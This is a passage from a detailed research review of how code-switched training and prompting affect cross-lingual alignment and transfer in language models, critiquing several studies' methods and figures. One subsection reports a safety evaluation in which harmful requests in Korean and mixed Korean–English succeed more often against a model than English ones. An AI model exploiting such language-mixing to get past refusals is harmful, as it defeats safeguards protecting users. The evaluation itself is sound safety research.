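A more important difference between the studies is the layer they measured. Huang and colleagues say they analyzed "the embedding layer", and they represent a sentence by the average of its token embeddings. If these are the vectors that enter the first layer, the model has not yet combined the words, and "the dog bit the man" gets the same vector as "the man bit the dog". Rooryck and colleagues measured deeper layers and corrected for hubs. Some difference in measurement like this is needed to explain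 why Dutch retrieval without any switching was 78.5% in the trilingual models but only about 14% in the bilingual ones.

Measuring at the embedding layer could therefore hide much of any improvement. It is less likely to make an improvement look like a decline, because Rooryck and colleagues report that switching improved retrieval at every layer. Switching also barely changed the input vectors of their models, whereas Huang and colleagues found that it reorganised the Chinese vectors. The Chinese models also did worse on the grammar test, and the choice of layer doesn't affect that result because the test uses the probabilities that a model gives to sentences.

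The remaining possible cause is the switched text itself. Huang and colleagues suspect that their dictionary was noisy and that the noise does more harm when two languages are very different. Tagger errors can't be the main problem, because the variants that could switch any word didn't need a tagger and did just as badly. Wrong translations may plausibly explain why retrieval failed to improve, since they would make the switched text resemble Rooryck and colleagues' text with random foreign words, which also lowered retrieval slightly.

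Wrong translations are a less convincing explanation for the damage to Chinese grammar. The trilingual models still scored 72.5% on the grammar test when trained with random foreign words, which are surely no more accurate than a dictionary's translations. The comparison is imperfect because the random words were added to Chinese text without removing anything, and two thirds of the documents contained none. Huang and colleagues' program replaced Chinese words, and it did so throughout the corpus when the switching rate was fixed. But the models with a falling switching rate spent the last quarter of training on text with no switching, and they scored no more than 56.0%. That text may have come too late to help. If a single learning-rate schedule covered all four phases, the learning rate had already dropped to about 15% of its peak when the last phase began.

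The way the program divided Chinese into words could explain more. If it replaced 音 in 音乐 with "sound", it would leave behind 乐, which would no longer refer to music. Replacing 10% of the characters could spoil a much larger share of the words. English words would stay whole because spaces separate them.

Another possibility is that preparing the Chinese text for switching altered all of it, for example by leaving spaces between characters. The tokenizer, which Huang and colleagues trained on the original text, would then have split the training text into different tokens than the test text. This would affect all four variants alike, from the start of training and only in Chinese. It could also have persisted into the last phase, if the text for that phase went through the same program.

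This is speculation, but Zeng and colleagues found that tokenization affected their models more than the mixture of languages did. In one experiment, they replaced the Spanish half of an English–Spanish corpus with random characters. English performance fell sharply when they retrained the tokenizer on the new corpus, but hardly at all when they kept the old one.

### Separating the explanations

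Settling the effect of the layer would require no new training. Rooryck and colleagues' download page, drooryck's *multilingual-macaroni-models*, lists three seeds for each of the eight conditions. Anyone could average the token embeddings in these models and rank sentences by plain cosine similarity. If the switched models then do worse than the unswitched ones in English–Chinese retrieval, the two studies disagree mainly because of how they measured alignment. Huang and colleagues could also repeat their own test at layers 6 to 11, with the correction for hubs.

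To find out what was wrong with the text, an experimenter could start from one English–Chinese corpus, have the program choose which words to switch, and then train on four versions of the result:

| What goes in the chosen places | What it tests |
|---|---|
| The original words, after all the same processing | Damage from how the program divides and rejoins Chinese |
| The dictionary's translations | The method as Huang and colleagues used it |
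| Translations that a large language model picks to fit the context | The quality of the translations |
| Random words from the other language | Mixing without shared meaning |

An unprocessed corpus would serve as the baseline. If performance on Chinese grammar collapses even when the original words are put back, switching isn't the cause. If it holds up, and retrieval improves with the language model's translations but not with the dictionary's, the dictionary was the problem. If retrieval doesn't improve even with good translations, the likely cause is the choice of where to switch, because the language model in the trilingual study could limit its switches to places where the grammar allowed them.

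Another pair of runs could switch words only in the English documents, to test whether the direction of switching matters. With three seeds of each version, the whole experiment would take about two days on a single GPU.

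## Hindi–English encoders trained further on code-mixed text

The BabyLM models learned from text that software had code-switched. People who speak Hindi and English write huge amounts of code-mixed text themselves on social media, usually spelling the Hindi in Roman letters. For example, "Mujhe yeh song pasand hai" ("I like this song") is a Hindi sentence with the English word "song" in it. A Hindi newspaper would use the Devanagari script and write मुझे यह गाना पसंद है.

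In *Neither Here Nor There*, Mazumder, Pathak and colleagues (2026) studied encoders that already handled Hindi and English and were then trained further on code-switched text, which they call code-mixed. After this training, the encoders' representations of English were closer to those of code-mixed text. But when all the code-mixed text was in Roman letters, the representations of English and standard Hindi moved apart.

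### The models and the test

In *L3Cube-HingCorpus and HingBERT*, Nayak and Joshi (2022) collected 52.9 million sentences from Twitter, all in Roman letters and each with at least two Hindi and two English words. They further trained existing encoders, including XLM-R, to predict hidden words in about 48 million of these sentences, with two passes over the text. They named the further-trained XLM-R Hing-RoBERTa. They also used transliteration software to make a Devanagari copy of the tweets, and trained another version, Hing-RoBERTa-Mixed, on both scripts.

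Mazumder and colleagues tested the models on 21,139 triples, each with a code-mixed sentence, an English version and a Hindi version in Devanagari. For a sentence in one form, the model had to pick the translation from 11 candidates of similar length in another form, so random guessing would succeed 9% of the time.

Most of the code-mixed sentences came with an English translation but no Hindi one, so the researchers used Google Translate to produce the missing Hindi translations. The English and Hindi sentences are therefore unusually close translations, which may be partly why XLM-R matches them with each other better than it matches either with code-mixed text. But this can't explain differences between models, because every model gets the same sentences.

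| Retrieval | XLM-R | Hing-RoBERTa | Hing-RoBERTa-Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to code-mixed, last layer | 50.6% | 64.9% | 87.0% |
| English to Hindi, last layer | 58.8% | 15.0% | 83.2% |
| Hindi to code-mixed, last layer | 38.4% | 26.2% | 72.9% |
| English to code-mixed, average of layers | 67.8% | 69.4% | 72.1% |
| English to Hindi, average of layers | 68.6% | 54.3% | 64.7% |

### The trade-off

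Training on Roman-script tweets raised English-to-code-mixed retrieval, measured at the last layer, by 14 points but cut English-to-Hindi retrieval by 44 points. The pattern also held in a test with 100 wrong candidates instead of ten, where English-to-Hindi retrieval fell from 36.7% to 3.6%.

Mazumder and colleagues think the tweets connect English only with romanized Hindi. Code-mixed text shares an alphabet and many words with English, so training moves English representations closer to those of code-mixed text, while Devanagari Hindi representations stay farther away. This fits the proposed mechanism, since "pasand" appears near English words in the tweets and पसंद never does.

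The retrieval gain for code-mixed text may overstate how well the model aligns Hindi with English. "Mujhe yeh song pasand hai" and "I like this song" both contain "song", so a model could match them without connecting "pasand" with "like". Retrieval might have improved only because the model got better at picking out English words in messy tweets. A stricter test would match English sentences with romanized Hindi sentences that contain no English words.

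The study also lacks a matched baseline, such as XLM-R trained on the same number of Roman-script tweets, each in a single language. A model trained on 48 million sentences without any Devanagari might get worse at processing that script whether or not the sentences mix languages. The fall in English-to-Hindi retrieval could therefore be due mostly to the missing script rather than to code-switching.

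The results for mBERT look similar, with English-to-Hindi retrieval of 74.9% in mBERT and 32.3% in the further-trained model. But the two models may not be directly comparable. Mazumder and colleagues list the further-trained model as "hing-bert", Nayak and Joshi's name for a model that started from the original English BERT. If that is the model Mazumder and colleagues tested, it may have had little ability in Hindi before the further training.

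### Script and layer

Hing-RoBERTa-Mixed avoids this trade-off. With Devanagari in the training text, English moved closer to both code-mixed text and Hindi in the last layer. It isn't clear how much of this comes from the script alone, because the two-script corpus is also about twice as large. The corpus contains the same tweets in both scripts, so "pasand" and पसंद appear in matching contexts, which should pull their representations together, as with "music" and 音乐.

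Averaged over all 12 layers, however, Hing-RoBERTa-Mixed does slightly worse than XLM-R at English-to-Hindi retrieval. The deficit comes from the first three layers, where XLM-R scores between 61% and almost 100% and Hing-RoBERTa-Mixed between 29% and 60%. In the last six, the mixed-script model is ahead, averaging 58% against 52%. Hing-RoBERTa still finds 51% of the Hindi translations at layer 8 but only 20% at layer 9 and 12% at layer 10, so measuring only the middle layers would miss most of this decline.

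The averages also include some scores that are hard to believe. At layer 6, all three models match English with Hindi 100% of the time, and at layer 7 they are back to about 50%. Accuracy over thousands of sentences is unlikely to drop that much from one layer to the next. Ties may be the cause, though this is a guess. If a few very large numbers dominate every vector at layer 6, all the candidates could get the same score after rounding, and a program that lists the right answer first might then always pick it.

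### What happens to transfer from English to Hindi

The last layer matters most for transfer in these encoders, because a classifier takes its input from that layer. Mazumder and colleagues fine-tuned the encoders to classify tweets by sentiment and to detect hate speech. They trained separately on code-mixed, English and Hindi versions of the tweets, and tested each resulting model on all three versions.

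The table gives results after training in English, so the Hindi columns measure transfer. The scores are macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms for each label, then averages over the labels. The maximum score is 1.

| Model | English-to-Hindi retrieval | Sentiment, English test | Sentiment, Hindi test | Hate speech, English test | Hate speech, Hindi test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
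| XLM-R | 58.8% | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Hing-RoBERTa | 15.0% | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| Hing-RoBERTa-Mixed | 83.2% | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.66 |

Hing-RoBERTa learned both tasks in English at least as well as XLM-R, but almost nothing carried over to Hindi. Its 0.39 on hate speech is what a classifier would get by labelling every tweet as harmless. The test set has 457 tweets, of which 291 are not hateful, so such a classifier scores

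$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{2 \times 291}{457 + 291} + 0\right) = 0.389,$$

and the published figure is 0.3890.

Hing-RoBERTa lost the ability to apply what it learned from English to Hindi text, but it could still handle Hindi when trained on it. After training on Hindi tweets, it scores 0.72 on sentiment and 0.67 on hate speech in Hindi, about the same as XLM-R, which scores 0.69 on both.

These results are better evidence for the second link than the BabyLM benchmark could provide. Retrieval and transfer both fell sharply with Roman-script training, and both were high when the training text included Devanagari. But three models are too few to establish that one caused the other, and the results are less consistent for transfer from Hindi to English. After fine-tuning in Hindi, Hing-RoBERTa scores only 0.40 on English hate speech but 0.74 on English sentiment, slightly above XLM-R. Fine-tuning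 may have reconnected the languages in the sentiment task, which has about four times as many training examples.

### Pulling three versions of a sentence together

Mazumder and colleagues then tried to repair the trade-off by training the encoders on 80% of the triples. Fazili and Jyothi (2022), in *Aligning Multilingual Embeddings for Improved Code-switched Natural Language Understanding*, had already improved performance on Hindi–English tasks by aligning word representations with parallel text. Mazumder and colleagues work with whole sentences and all three forms at once. If $e$, $h$ and $c$ are the vectors of the English, Hindi and code-mixed versions of a sentence, the added loss is

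$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \frac{1}{3}\Big[(1-\cos(e,h)) + (1-\cos(e,c)) + (1-\cos(h,c))\Big],$$

averaged over the sentences in a batch. The model minimises this loss, with a weight of 0.05, together with its original training loss. Nothing in the added loss pushes unrelated sentences apart. A model could reduce it to zero by giving every sentence the same vector, so the original training task has to keep sentences distinct.

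To judge the result, the researchers define a Cross-Lingual Alignment Score (CLAS). For each of the three language pairs $p$, let $A_p^{\rightarrow}$ and $A_p^{\leftarrow}$ be the retrieval accuracies in the two directions, and $\bar{A}_p$ their average. Then

$$\text{CLAS} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_p \bar{A}_p \;-\; \frac{1}{3}\sum_p \left|A_p^{\rightarrow} - A_p^{\leftarrow}\right| \;-\; \text{SD}_p(\bar{A}_p),$$

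where SD is the standard deviation over the three pairs. A model gets a high score if it is accurate and about equally good in every direction and for every pair. For XLM-R, the average accuracy is 48.9, the average gap between directions is 2.2 and the standard deviation is 7.1, so CLAS is 39.5.

The penalties in CLAS can rank a trained model below random guessing. Random guessing scores 9.1 because it is equally inaccurate everywhere and so receives no penalty. Hing-RoBERTa scores 3.7, even though it correctly matches English and code-mixed text about two thirds of the time.

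With the added loss, Hing-RoBERTa's CLAS rose to 59.0. Transfer from English to Hindi also recovered, to 0.62 on sentiment and 0.69 on hate speech. Hing-RoBERTa-Mixed's CLAS barely changed, from 73.1 to 73.5, since its representations of the two languages were already close. The method also raised CLAS in two other models, from 33.6 to 51.5 in IndicBERT-v2 and from 22.1 to 79.6 in Qwen3-Embedding.

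It is less clear that the added loss caused the improvement, because the triples themselves give the model new Hindi text to learn from. Mazumder and colleagues also trained variants of mBERT and XLM-R on the same triples without the added loss. The table compares the variants on last-layer CLAS and on consistency, which is the average macro-F1 over the three test languages minus its standard deviation. The consistency figures are averages over the three training languages.

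| Model and measure | Before | Triples without the added loss | Triples with the added loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT, CLAS | 14.2 | 15.1 | 51.0 |
| mBERT, sentiment consistency | 0.401 | 0.467 | 0.490 |
| mBERT, hate-speech consistency | 0.522 | 0.575 | 0.595 |
| XLM-R, CLAS | 39.5 | 43.9 | 47.5 |
| XLM-R, sentiment consistency | 0.572 | 0.590 | 0.599 |
| XLM-R, hate-speech consistency | 0.631 | 0.602 | 0.670 |

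In mBERT, the triples alone produced nearly three quarters of the gain in consistency on both tasks but left CLAS almost unchanged, so much of the improvement in behaviour came without any visible improvement in last-layer alignment. The added loss made a clearer difference to XLM-R on hate speech, where the triples alone made results worse.

XLM-R's eight-point gain in CLAS also overstates the method's benefit. Average accuracy rose by only 3.4 points, and the rest of the gain came from accuracy becoming more even across retrieval directions. This was partly because accuracy in the strongest direction, English to Hindi, fell from 58.8% to 53.4%. Training without the added loss raised it to 63.9%.

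InfoNCE, a contrastive loss that also pushes unrelated sentences apart, raised mBERT's CLAS by another 36 points, to 86.8. Average consistency improved little, reaching 0.528 on sentiment, which is better than with the simpler loss, and 0.591 on hate speech, which is no better.

### Where decoders place a mixed question

Mazumder and colleagues also found that the English version of a sentence predicts its code-mixed representation better than the Hindi version does. In *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), Park, Yoon and colleagues asked a similar question about large decoders. They tested ten existing models without training them on switched text. They gave the models factual questions that mixed English with one of nine other languages, and checked whether each question's representation was closer to that of its English version or that of its version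 in the other language.

Some questions had English as the matrix language, as in "Who wrote 오만과 편견?", which has the Korean title of *Pride and Prejudice*. Others put English words into the other language's grammar, as in "누가 Pride and Prejudice를 썼나요?". If $r_c$, $r_e$ and $r_o$ are the average token vectors of the mixed question, the English version and the other-language version, the anchor bias at a given layer is

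$$\text{AB} = \frac{\cos(r_c, r_e) - \cos(r_c, r_o)}{1-\mu},$$

where $\mu$ is the average similarity of unrelated questions at that layer. A positive value means that the mixed question is closer to English. The researchers average it over the upper half of the layers.

| Question | Anchor bias | Answer score (F1, out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| English | – | 14.8 |
| Mixed, English grammar | +0.25 | 11.3 |
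| Mixed, other language's grammar | −0.32 | 8.7 |
| Other language | – | 6.7 |

Across combinations of model and question type, anchor bias correlated at 0.485 with the change in score relative to English, so scores tended to drop less on questions that stayed closer to English.

Vocabulary seems to matter more than grammar, which Park and colleagues emphasise. Questions with English grammar also contained more English, averaging 59% of tokens compared with 40% for the others. When only questions with 45–55% English tokens were compared, the difference in anchor bias between the two grammars fell from 1.30 to 0.38 in one model and from 1.74 to 0.55 in another. Rearranging English questions into Korean word order moved them only partway towards Korean.

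The amount of English in a question could also explain much of the correlation with accuracy. These models answer best in English, so a question with more English may be both closer to the English version and easier to answer. Position between the languages also doesn't account for every loss in accuracy. Questions with randomly switched words were almost exactly midway between the languages (anchor bias −0.03) and lost 5.2 points, while questions with selectively switched content words were slightly further from English (−0.10) but lost only 4.4.

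Park and colleagues ran a more direct test by changing the representations rather than the questions. In the last 30% of layers, they moved the vectors of the non-English tokens towards the average of the English tokens in the same question. The average score across 13 models rose from 8.8 to 9.6, compared with 8.9 when they moved the vectors in a random direction. The position of the vectors therefore seems to have a small effect of its own on accuracy.

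Park and colleagues also rewrote the Hindi parts of 49 mixed questions in Roman letters, and the questions with Hindi grammar moved further towards Hindi, from −1.02 to −3.03. A shared alphabet evidently doesn't draw Hindi towards English in every model. *Evaluating Cross-lingual Knowledge Consistency in Code-Mixed vis-a-vis Indian Languages using IndicKLAR* (2026) reports that putting English words into questions in Indian languages raised accuracy by 10–20% over both the native-script and the fully romanized versions, so most of the benefit came from the English words and not from the Roman letters.

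## Code-switched training of models that are already pretrained

Further training on tweets changed which languages the Hindi–English encoders represented similarly. Developers of larger models also train them further when adding a language. To get a model that works well in Korean, they usually start with one trained mostly on English or Chinese and continue pretraining it on Korean text. This improves its Korean but tends to make its English worse, because the new training overwrites some of what the model knew, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

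In *Code-Switching Curriculum Learning for Multilingual Transfer in LLMs*, Yoo, Park and colleagues (2024) tried to improve this step with the three-stage curriculum that Rooryck and colleagues later used in training from scratch. The idea came from people learning a second language, who often mix words at first, then manage whole sentences, and eventually speak the language without switching.

### Three stages of Korean

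For the word-level stage, GPT-4o merged pairs of Korean and English sentences into mixed ones, such as "오늘 talk에서는 a different idea를 말씀드리려고 합니다" ("In today's talk I want to present a different idea"). Korean was the matrix language, and the sentences switched language 5.3 times on average. In the sentence-level stage, Korean and English sentences alternated, and each continued the one before it instead of translating it. The last stage had equal amounts of ordinary Korean and English. Each stage contained a billion tokens.

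The main experiment used Qwen 2 with 7 billion parameters. K-MMLU and CLIcK are multiple-choice tests in Korean. The translation score is COMET, a trained model's estimate of translation quality.

| Further training | K-MMLU | CLIcK | English MMLU | English to Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 44.2% | 70.3% | 70.1 |
| Korean | 50.3% | 52.7% | 62.8% | 78.3 |
| Korean and English | 49.8% | 55.1% | 66.7% | 78.3 |
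| Curriculum | 54.1% | 64.6% | 67.0% | 80.2 |

The curriculum clearly helps with Korean. The model keeps its English almost entirely because the training text includes English, although Yoo and colleagues credit the curriculum. Ordinary training on both languages kept English MMLU within 0.3 points of the curriculum's score.

The gains extend to other languages and models. With the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2, the curriculum beat ordinary bilingual training on translated MMLU questions by 4.2 points in Japanese, 7.9 in Indonesian and 10.5 in Korean. The gains in Korean were 5.9 points with Gemma 2 and 7.1 with Phi 3.5. The curriculum and ordinary bilingual training both raised the share of the models' Korean summaries that contained some language switching from 0.7% to 3.6%.

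### Which part of the curriculum matters

Yoo and colleagues took the curriculum apart using the smaller Qwen 2:

| Further training | K-MMLU | CLIcK | English to Korean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9% | 27.1% | 52.4 |
| Korean and English | 29.0% | 33.9% | 55.0 |
| Word-level switching only | 37.8% | 42.9% | 53.8 |
| Sentence-level switching only | 34.7% | 40.1% | 54.7 |
| All three kinds, random order | 38.5% | 44.1% | 61.2 |
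| All three kinds, curriculum order | 39.1% | 44.3% | 63.8 |

Word-level switching alone produced almost nine tenths of the curriculum's gain on K-MMLU over ordinary bilingual training. Ordering the stages added only 0.6 points on K-MMLU and 0.2 on CLIcK, which could easily be noise, since the paper reports no repeated runs. Order seems to matter more for translation, but the paper gives two translation scores for the ordinary bilingual model, 55.0 and 60.9, apparently on the same test. The curriculum's advantage is therefore either 8.8 or 2.9 points.

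It is also unclear whether the ordinary bilingual model trained on as many tokens as the full curriculum. The word-level result makes this less of a concern, because a single stage should not have had more text than the bilingual model. An effect of content is harder to rule out, because the switched text came from collections of translated sentences and the monolingual text came largely from other sources. Yoo and colleagues did not train a model on the same translated sentences without mixing the languages, so some of the gain could come from the sentences' subject matter or from training on the same material in two languages.

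The quality of the switching made little difference to Korean MMLU accuracy, which was 49.4% with GPT-4o's mixed sentences, 49.3% with those of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and 49.3% when a program replaced random Korean nouns with English words from a dictionary. In Huang and colleagues' models, however, dictionary switching badly damaged Chinese. One likely reason for the difference is that Qwen 2 already had some ability in Korean, so a few wrong translations could do less harm. Korean also puts spaces between words, which makes a program less likely to cut one in half, and only one of the curriculum's three stages varied.

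If crude switching works as well as careful switching, it would be useful to know whether the inserted words need to be translations at all. Rooryck and colleagues answered this question for small models with a random-word control, but Yoo and colleagues did not include one.

Korean MMLU accuracy was 49.4% with Korean as the matrix language and 43.6% with English, compared with 38.9% from ordinary training. This looks like the reverse of what Wang, Li and colleagues found with Chinese, where inserting Chinese words into English text worked more reliably. But sentences with a Korean matrix also contain more Korean, which may be enough to explain the higher accuracy in a model with weak Korean.

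The curriculum's lead in Korean shrank as Yoo and colleagues increased the monolingual text from 1 billion to 8 billion tokens. This fits the earlier experiments with models trained from scratch, in which code-switching seemed to matter most when a model had little text in the second language.

### Alignment inferred from answers

Yoo and colleagues say the curriculum improves cross-lingual alignment, but they did not measure representations. They inferred alignment from task scores and from the share of MMLU questions that the 7-billion-parameter model answered correctly in both English and Korean. This share rose from 44.3% with ordinary bilingual training to 46.4% with the curriculum.

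Better Korean would raise the share even if the model stored its knowledge of the two languages separately. Suppose it answers a proportion $p_E$ of the questions correctly in English and $p_K$ in Korean. If success in one language were independent of success in the other, it would get

$$p_{\text{both}} = p_E \times p_K$$

of them right in both. The published figures are enough to compare this with what happened:

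| Further training | Correct in English | Correct in Korean | Correct in both | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3% | 61.0% | 41.6% | 41.7% |
| Korean and English | 66.7% | 65.0% | 44.3% | 43.4% |
| Curriculum | 67.0% | 66.5% | 46.4% | 44.6% |

Higher accuracy alone would produce more than half of the rise from 44.3% to 46.4%. The remainder, about one point, could reflect shared knowledge, but it is a small effect. The figures are also odd because the answers agree barely more than they would by chance. Some questions are hard in any language, so answers should agree well beyond chance even in a model with no shared representations.

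Earlier, Li and colleagues measured alignment directly in PreAlign, a method that aligned words before pretraining and then code-switched some input words to keep the aligned words close. Code-switching alone made the similarity of matching words rise faster, but it did little to improve the transfer of facts. The full method still helped at 1.3 billion parameters, raising accuracy on facts learned in English and tested in Chinese from 49.6% to 71.1%. These models were all trained from scratch, whereas Qwen 2 had already been trained on English and Korean before the curriculum began, so its representations may have had less room to change.

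### A small test of safety

Models tend to be easier to misuse in languages with less training data. Yoo and colleagues attribute this to the uneven supply of safety data across languages and call it a spurious correlation between language resources and safety. They reasoned that if the curriculum aligned Korean with English, refusals learned in English should carry over better to Korean.

They tested two versions of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2, one given ordinary Korean and English training and the other trained with the curriculum. Both received harmful requests from the existing collections MultiJail and CSRT, and each request appeared in English, Korean and mixed-language versions. GPT-4o scored each reply from 0 to 1 for attack success (how harmful it was), refusal, and comprehension of the request. The table gives the averages as percentages.

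| Language of request | Attack success, ordinary | Attack success, curriculum | Refusal, ordinary | Refusal, curriculum | Comprehension, ordinary | Comprehension, curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.3 | 27.0 | 82.0 | 82.4 | 90.1 | 90.4 |
| Korean | 34.8 | 34.1 | 71.5 | 72.8 | 84.7 | 86.7 |
| Mixed | 38.6 | 35.2 | 68.2 | 70.1 | 80.3 | 85.4 |

Refusal and attack success rates can add up to more than 100% because a reply that opens with a refusal and then gives harmful help counts towards both.

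The gap in attack success between Korean and English shrank from 8.5 points to 7.1, as attack success fell by 0.7 points in Korean and rose by 0.7 points in English. With no repeated runs or measure of uncertainty, changes this small are very weak evidence that the curriculum made the model safer or less safe in either language.

For mixed requests, attack success fell by 3.4 points even though the model understood the requests better, which could have made its harmful answers more useful. The curriculum trained on mixed text, so the model may have learned to read mixed sentences well enough to recognise a harmful one, without any change in how it represents ordinary Korean.

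Yoo and colleagues also left out the original Qwen 2. Further pretraining can weaken earlier safety training, so the curriculum may have made the model safer or may only have done less damage than ordinary training. Establishing a weaker link between the amount of data in a language and safety would take a range of languages, but the experiment included only one besides English. Yoo and colleagues could have started with the Japanese and Indonesian versions of the model they had already trained.

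### Instructions in four languages

Code-switching can also be introduced later, during instruction tuning, when a model learns to carry out tasks from worked examples. Asano, Baek and Yamasaki (2026), in *Beyond Bilingual Transfer*, generated about 200,000 English reading-comprehension questions, translated them into Japanese, Korean and Chinese, and mixed the languages within each example. The passage changes language from sentence to sentence, the question may be in another language, and the four answer options are all in one language. For comparison, they trained on the same number of single-language examples, with all the English ones first, then the Japanese, and so on.

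With all four languages, mixing raised Gemma-2-2B's average accuracy on Belebele, a reading test translated by experts, from 73.5% to 78.1%. With English and one other language, average gains were 0.4 to 1.8 points, no larger than the variation among the three runs. Qwen2-1.5B hardly benefited in any setting tested, with changes from −0.1 to +0.8 points.

Asano and colleagues did not measure representations, and the pattern of gains gives little reason to think alignment produced them. In the four-language setting, English improved by 4.9 points and the other languages by 4.3 to 4.7. If mixing languages had mainly helped skills transfer from English to the other languages, English should have gained less than they did.

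There are simpler explanations. If the unmixed examples are grouped by language, the model sees only one language at the end of training, whereas a model trained on mixed examples sees all of them throughout. Shuffling the unmixed examples would remove this difference. Mixing also makes the task harder. When a passage is in English and its answer options are in Chinese, a model can't find the answer by matching words, so it may learn to rely more on the meaning of the text in every language.

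### Reasoning that moves out of English

Models that write out their reasoning before answering often reason in English even when the question is in Thai. Forcing them to reason in Thai usually lowers their accuracy. In *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid that loss in French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean and Thai by changing the language gradually.

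They first took English solutions to problems, translated 30% of the lines into one of these languages, and fine-tuned Qwen3 base models on the result together with ordinary English solutions. Then came reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Let $\text{SLC}$ be the share of reasoning steps written in the target language, leaving out steps that are only mathematics, and let $\tau$ be a threshold. The reward is

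$$r = \begin{cases} 1.1 & \text{correct answer and } \text{SLC} \ge \tau\\ 1 & \text{correct answer, } \text{SLC} < \tau\\ 0.1 & \text{wrong answer}\\ 0 & \text{broken format or repetitive text.}\end{cases}$$

The threshold starts at 10%. Every 40 training steps, it rises by 10 percentage points, up to a maximum of 95%, if at least 90% of the correct answers meet it. A correct answer always earns much more reward than the right language, which discourages sacrificing accuracy for Thai.

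The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter model on MMATH, a set of mathematics competition problems, averaged over the five languages. The last column counts an answer only if at least 90% of the reasoning was in the language of the question.

| Reinforcement learning | Correct | Correct, in the right language |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards correct answers only | 40.0% | 0.1% |
| Also rewards the target language from the start | 31.8% | 30.2% |
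| M-Thinker (adds a stronger model as judge) | 38.8% | 34.0% |
| Progressive code-switching | 38.3% | 37.1% |

Progressive code-switching got the model to reason in the target language while losing less than two points of accuracy. Much of this result seems to be due to the schedule. When Wang and colleagues kept the mixed-language start but immediately rewarded every increase in target-language use, accuracy was lower throughout training than with the progressive schedule, and only slightly higher than when they rewarded the target language from the start.

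Of the three training studies, only Wang and colleagues' examined the models' internal representations. They computed MEXA against English at each layer. In the middle layers, the progressively trained model scored about as high as the one that reasons in English, and higher than the one rewarded for the target language from the start. In the upper layers, where a model prepares its output, it scored lowest of all. So the progressively trained model seems to have kept its representations close to English in the layers many researchers associate with reasoning, and to have moved away only near the output.

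The two models with high MEXA scores in the middle layers were also more accurate than the one with low scores. But this compares only three models, and pushing a model into Thai too quickly could harm its alignment and its mathematics separately. Code-switching did not raise alignment above that of the model rewarded only for correct answers, which did not train on mixed solutions. It is better described as preserving alignment that a more abrupt change of language would have weakened. Wang and colleagues do not report MEXA scores for the version without the gradual schedule, which would have helped separate the effect of the mixed text from that of the pace.

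### Switching in the prompt instead

A prompt can also move a model gradually from one language to another without training. Yoo, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Code-Switching as Inference-Time Cross-Lingual Representational Alignment for LLMs*, gave models five worked examples. Each one restates a question in five versions, from no English through 25%, 50% and 75% to all English, and then answers it. The model then does the same with a new question. Its weights stay fixed, so any effect on its representations lasts only while the prompt is in use.

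All four large models tested showed similar patterns. These are the results for Qwen3-32B on Global MMLU. The middle column averages French, Korean and Yoruba, each tested with examples in that language. The last column covers Swahili and Telugu, which never appear in the examples.

| Prompt | Language of the examples | Swahili and Telugu |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 68.6% | 39.4% |
| Five English examples | 70.8% | 41.2% |
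| Instruction to translate into English first | 74.5% | 42.0% |
| Instruction to translate gradually, no examples | 74.6% | 42.0% |
| Gradual examples, no instruction | 74.2% | 45.7% |
| Gradual examples and instruction | 76.8% | 46.0% |

The main reported gain of 6.0 points is relative to giving the model five English examples. Telling the model to translate first gains 3.7 points, and the gradual approach adds another 2.3 while using about two and a half times as many tokens. Gradual translation without examples did no better than ordinary translation, because the model tended to go directly from Korean to English. The gradual approach helps more in Swahili and Telugu, where it beats the instruction to translate by 4.0 points. Reversing the direction, so that the examples and instruction moved from English to the other language, lowered the score from 76.8% to 75.0%. When the model could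 also reason at length before answering, the full method scored 81.1%, compared with 78.8% for the best alternative.

The evidence about representations is much more limited than the title suggests. Yoo and colleagues took the vectors at each layer of Qwen3-32B for Korean questions, with and without the gradual prompt, and for the English versions. They reduced the vectors with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation, and plotted them. With the gradual prompt, the Korean questions moved towards the English ones. Yoo and colleagues report no retrieval accuracy, cosine gap or other alignment score. The plot also leaves out the Korean questions under the instruction to translate, so the shift may not be specific to gradual switching.

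It is also unclear which text the plotted vectors cover. If they cover only the original Korean question, the mixed versions the model writes afterwards cannot have affected them, because a decoder's vectors do not depend on later text. Any shift must then come from the instruction and examples that precede the question. If the vectors also cover the mixed versions, they would look more English in any case because those versions contain English words. A better test would take the vector at the point where the model is about to answer and check whether it is closer to the corresponding vector for the same question in English than to those for other English questions.

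## Encoders aligned on purpose and then tested on transfer

Most of the experiments so far changed a model's training text and then looked for changes in alignment and transfer. A more direct test of the second link, from alignment to transfer, is to train a model to give translations similar vectors and then check whether skills learned in English carry over better. Veitsman and colleagues did this with the 270-million-parameter version of XLM-R, using parallel sentences and including the similarity between translations in the loss. Their results bear on code-switched training only by analogy, because code-switched training trains a model to predict words and any alignment is a by-product.

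### Three losses in seven combinations

Veitsman and colleagues trained separate copies of XLM-R on German–English, English–Kazakh, Japanese–Kazakh and Korean–Kazakh sentence pairs. The total loss adds up to three parts, for sentences ($S$), tokens ($T$) and masked, or hidden, words ($M$):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \sum_{k \in \{S,\,T,\,M\}} \lambda_k \mathcal{L}_k,$$

where each $\lambda_k$ is 0 or 1. Leaving out the case where all three are 0, this gives seven combinations for each language pair, or 28 aligned models.

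The sentence loss works on a batch of $B$ translation pairs, which contains $2B$ sentences. If $z_k$ is the vector of sentence $k$, $z_{\text{pos}(k)}$ that of its translation, and $s$ cosine similarity, then

$$\mathcal{L}_S = -\frac{1}{2B}\sum_{k=1}^{2B} \log \frac{\exp\big(s(z_k, z_{\text{pos}(k)})\big)}{\sum_{j \neq k}\exp\big(s(z_k, z_j)\big)}.$$

The loss falls when a sentence is closer to its translation than to the other sentences in the batch. Those other sentences come from both languages, so the loss encourages strong alignment as Roy and colleagues define it.

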